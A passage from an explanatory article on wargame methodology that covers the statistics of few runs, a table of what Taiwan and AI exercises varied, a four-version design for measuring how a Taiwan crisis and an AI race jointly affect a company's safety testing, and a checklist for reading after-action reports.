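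These limits apply only to the game. A thousand runs would give an accurate estimate of how often such players start a nuclear war under one set of rules, but the real-world rate could be very different.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which they seldom are. No team in the 43 games of Intelligence Rising delayed the most advanced AI for safety reasons. Taken at face value, this means that teams would delay it less than about 7 percent of the time. But the three facilitators regularly compared notes, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that at least 39 of the games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. The 43 games therefore provide less information than 43 independent tests would, and the true upper limit is higher than 7 percent. However, many of these players already knew about the dangers of AI, which makes their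 refusal to wait more striking.

CSIS deliberately changed the assumptions across the 24 runs of its invasion game, so the runs aren't repeated samples. China won twice, both times in scenarios that removed most of the outside help for Taiwan, so the results don't mean it has a one-in-twelve chance of winning a war. If CSIS had played each of those scenarios ten times, China would probably have won far more often without any change in the real military balance.

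Only three runs used the base assumptions, and China won none of them. By the same arithmetic, its true rate of winning under those assumptions could be as high as 63 percent. That figure overstates the doubt, because China lost most of its landing fleet each time and readers can trace the losses through published rules. These three defeats are therefore much better evidence than three narrow ones would be.

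Combining runs from different games makes the results even harder to interpret. CIMSEC's *Red Dragon Rising*, a review of Taiwan wargames held between 2016 and 2023, found that outcomes ranged from a quick Taiwanese surrender to bloody Chinese failures, and that American and Taiwanese chances of success declined over the period. The decline may be real, but it could also come from a change in the kinds of games played, since different organisations ran them for different purposes.

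Rubel illustrates the problem with two imaginary games in which the same type of ship keeps sinking. One game tests the ship's defences, while in the other the umpires sink ships on purpose to see how commanders handle the reports. Counting both sets of losses would make the ship look more vulnerable than it is. Rubel therefore advises analysts to combine what they learn about a problem from different games and to ignore how often each event occurred.

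The American games about Vietnam in the 1960s are a possible counterexample. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, they kept pointing to a long and costly war even as the players, situations and designs changed. Agreement across different designs is stronger evidence than agreement among copies of one game, because a single bad rule can't explain it. However, shared beliefs could still explain it, and people are more likely to remember the games that turned out to be right.

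A game can even match reality by accident. The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly to jolt the players. Real progress was then closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts.

### What the main exercises varied

In this table, "varied" means the organisers deliberately changed something between runs, "fixed" means they decided it in advance, and "open" means it depended on what happened during play.

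| Exercise | War | AI progress | Chip supply | Opponent's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS invasion game | Varied | Left out | Left out | Open, but China had to invade |
| CSIS blockade game | Varied | Left out | Open, through the electricity supply | Fixed level of violence in 21 runs, open in five |
| CNAS chip game | Open | Left out | Fixed at the start, then open | Open |
| RAND chip exercise | Left out | Left out | Varied | Fixed |
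| Intelligence Rising | Open | Open | Open, as part of a single research score | Open |
| AI Futures Project's exercise | Open | Fixed | Open | Open |
| RAND's Two Moonshots | Left out | Fixed | Left out | Fixed |
| CSIS exercise for Congress | Fixed | Fixed | Left out | Open, with an AI agent as China |

None of these organisers varied both the war and AI progress, so none of the exercises can show how much one affects the other. Intelligence Rising comes closest, since both could change during a game. But players decided when China invaded Taiwan, and they may have chosen to invade mostly in games where the Chinese side was already falling behind. Comparing games with an invasion to games without one would then confuse the invasion's effects with its causes.

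A condition set by the organisers can also create a false result. In a US Naval War College game in 2000, a small group working for the organisers played the national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, the group made quick and aggressive decisions, which allowed the American commanders to strike first and win easily. The official report praised the speed that computer networks had given the commanders. Rubel, who was there, thought the leadership was too unrealistic to support that conclusion. A combined exercise could mislead in the same way about AI. If the president approves every plan within a minute, an AI that writes plans quickly will appear to have decided the outcome.

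### A test with four versions

To measure coupling, an organiser can run the same exercise with neither crisis, with only the Taiwan crisis, with only the AI crisis, and with both. Suppose the question is whether an American AI company keeps its safeguards, meaning that it still tests every new model for dangerous behaviour before using it. The Taiwan crisis is a Chinese quarantine. The AI crisis is a report that a Chinese laboratory is about to overtake the company. In these invented results, each version has ten runs, and the numbers show how often the safeguards survive:

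| | No AI crisis | AI crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No Taiwan crisis | 9 | 6 |
| Taiwan crisis | 7 | 1 |

The safeguards survive in nine runs with neither crisis, two fewer with the Taiwan crisis alone, and three fewer with the AI crisis alone. If these effects simply added up, the safeguards would survive in four of the ten runs with both crises (9 − 2 − 3). They survive in one, so the combination causes three more failures in the ten runs.

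Chance could easily produce that extra loss. Its standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary if someone repeated the whole test, depends on all four versions:

√[(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 10] ≈ 0.25

The extra loss is three in ten, with a standard error of about 2.5 in ten. Researchers usually want an effect to be at least two standard errors from zero, and this one is 1.2. If the proportions stayed the same, reaching two standard errors would take about 28 runs of each of the four versions, or 112 in all.

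Even 112 runs might not be enough. If the true extra loss were exactly three in ten, the measured extra loss would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. An organiser who wanted an 80 percent chance of detecting an extra loss of that size would need roughly 55 runs of each version, or 220 in all.

The organiser should also decide before play how to combine the separate effects. If each crisis removes a fixed number of survivals, the original nine fall by two for Taiwan and three for AI, leaving four. If each removes a fixed share, Taiwan leaves seven-ninths and AI leaves six-ninths of what remains, which predicts 4.7. Choosing between the two methods after seeing the results would make it too easy to find coupling.

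Overwork could also be mistaken for coupling. Players who face both crises have twice as much news to handle in the same time and may drop the safety tests because they are busy. Real leaders get overloaded too, but they have much larger staffs. The organiser can add unrelated problems, such as an earthquake or a banking scandal, to the other versions of the game so that every team has about the same workload.

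The organiser should assign teams to versions at random and spread the umpires evenly among them. The fighting should follow a script, so that the same number of chips gets through in every run with a quarantine. Rubel's *Then What?* argues that no single game can cover strategy, operations and tactics, and that organisers normally play one level and script or simplify the others. Because the fighting is scripted, the test can't show how AI affects the war. That would need another test, in which the China team chooses its own moves and the organiser measures a different outcome, such as whether China fires first.

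Similar experiments have been run before. Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, designed a RAND game so that they could change important variables and run it again. The Hoover Institution's *International Crisis War Game* (2020) deals with new technologies and nuclear threats. By then it had been run around the world for two years so that researchers could compare players from different countries. An article on the naval website CIMSEC says that several games under the same rules could show how different factors relate, but that they are hard to organize. If each run were as long as one of RAND's "Day After" exercises, 112 runs would take about 3,000 player hours, a little more than twice what RAND reported for a whole year of the series.

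### Cheaper options

An organiser who can't do 112 runs could drop two of the versions and compare the AI crisis alone with both crises together. In the invented example, that takes 20 runs, and the safeguards survive six times in one version and once in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6 percent of the time. This comparison shows what a Taiwan crisis adds to an AI crisis, but not whether the Taiwan crisis alone would have done as much damage.

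Another way to save money is to have each team play all four versions in a random order. This needs a quarter as many players, and differences between teams matter less. But by the third version the players will have worked out what the organisers are studying, and they may protect the safety tests for that reason.

The organiser could also record the share of compute that the company devotes to safety. A percentage contains more information than a yes or no, so fewer runs may be enough. But the percentage is hard to interpret, since a fall from 20 to 15 percent might make no difference to anyone's safety.

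Written scenarios are even cheaper. Several hundred people could each spend perhaps 20 minutes reading one of the four versions and making a single decision. That would provide plenty of data about first reactions but none about what happens after an opponent responds. Language models could play thousands of complete games, but their choices have matched people's poorly, so these games would be useful only for finding broken rules and promising questions.

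If the organisers have a budget for ten runs, the best plan is probably to use all ten to look for gaps in the version with both crises. If the players keep asking for something that doesn't exist, such as a legal way to share out scarce chips, the organisers will have found something useful without any statistics. They can test coupling separately with the written scenarios.

### A checklist for reading an after-action report

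1. Find out what the exercise was for and whether the organisers wrote down their question before play. If they ran it to train people, give little weight to who won.
2. List what the organisers varied, fixed, left open and left out. An exercise with a fixed pace of AI progress can't support a conclusion about what speeds AI up. Vatne, Guttelvik and colleagues (2022), in *Wargaming for the Purpose of Knowledge Development*, learned from Norwegian wargames how important it is to state such premises explicitly.
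3. Look for the numbers behind the AI, including how fast it improves and how likely its attacks are to work. Ask whether the main result would survive if those numbers were half as large.
4. Count the runs that used the same assumptions, and check whether they shared players or umpires.
5. Trace each important result to a player's decision, a rule, an umpire's ruling or a die roll. Rubel saw a small fleet beat a larger one in a classroom game after five lucky rolls in a row, at odds of about three in ten thousand.
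6. Look for results that the umpires reversed and for moves that they didn't allow the opponent to make.
7. Separate what players did from what they said afterwards. Rubel criticises a military organisation that gave more weight to findings that came up in many games, because the same senior experts attended one game after another and repeated their opinions.
8. Check who played each side and who made the rulings, especially if nobody played Taiwan or the AI companies.
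9. Compare the summary with the detailed account. Sponsors tend to overlook results that threaten their plans, and Rubel recommends that the head of the sponsoring organisation hear the findings directly from the people who ran the game.
10. Ask what someone could check without another game. Perla (2022), in *Wargaming and The Cycle of Research and Learning*, describes games as one tool alongside exercises, analysis, history and real operations. If players ran out of chips in the second month, for example, an analyst can ask data centre operators how many they actually have in stock.
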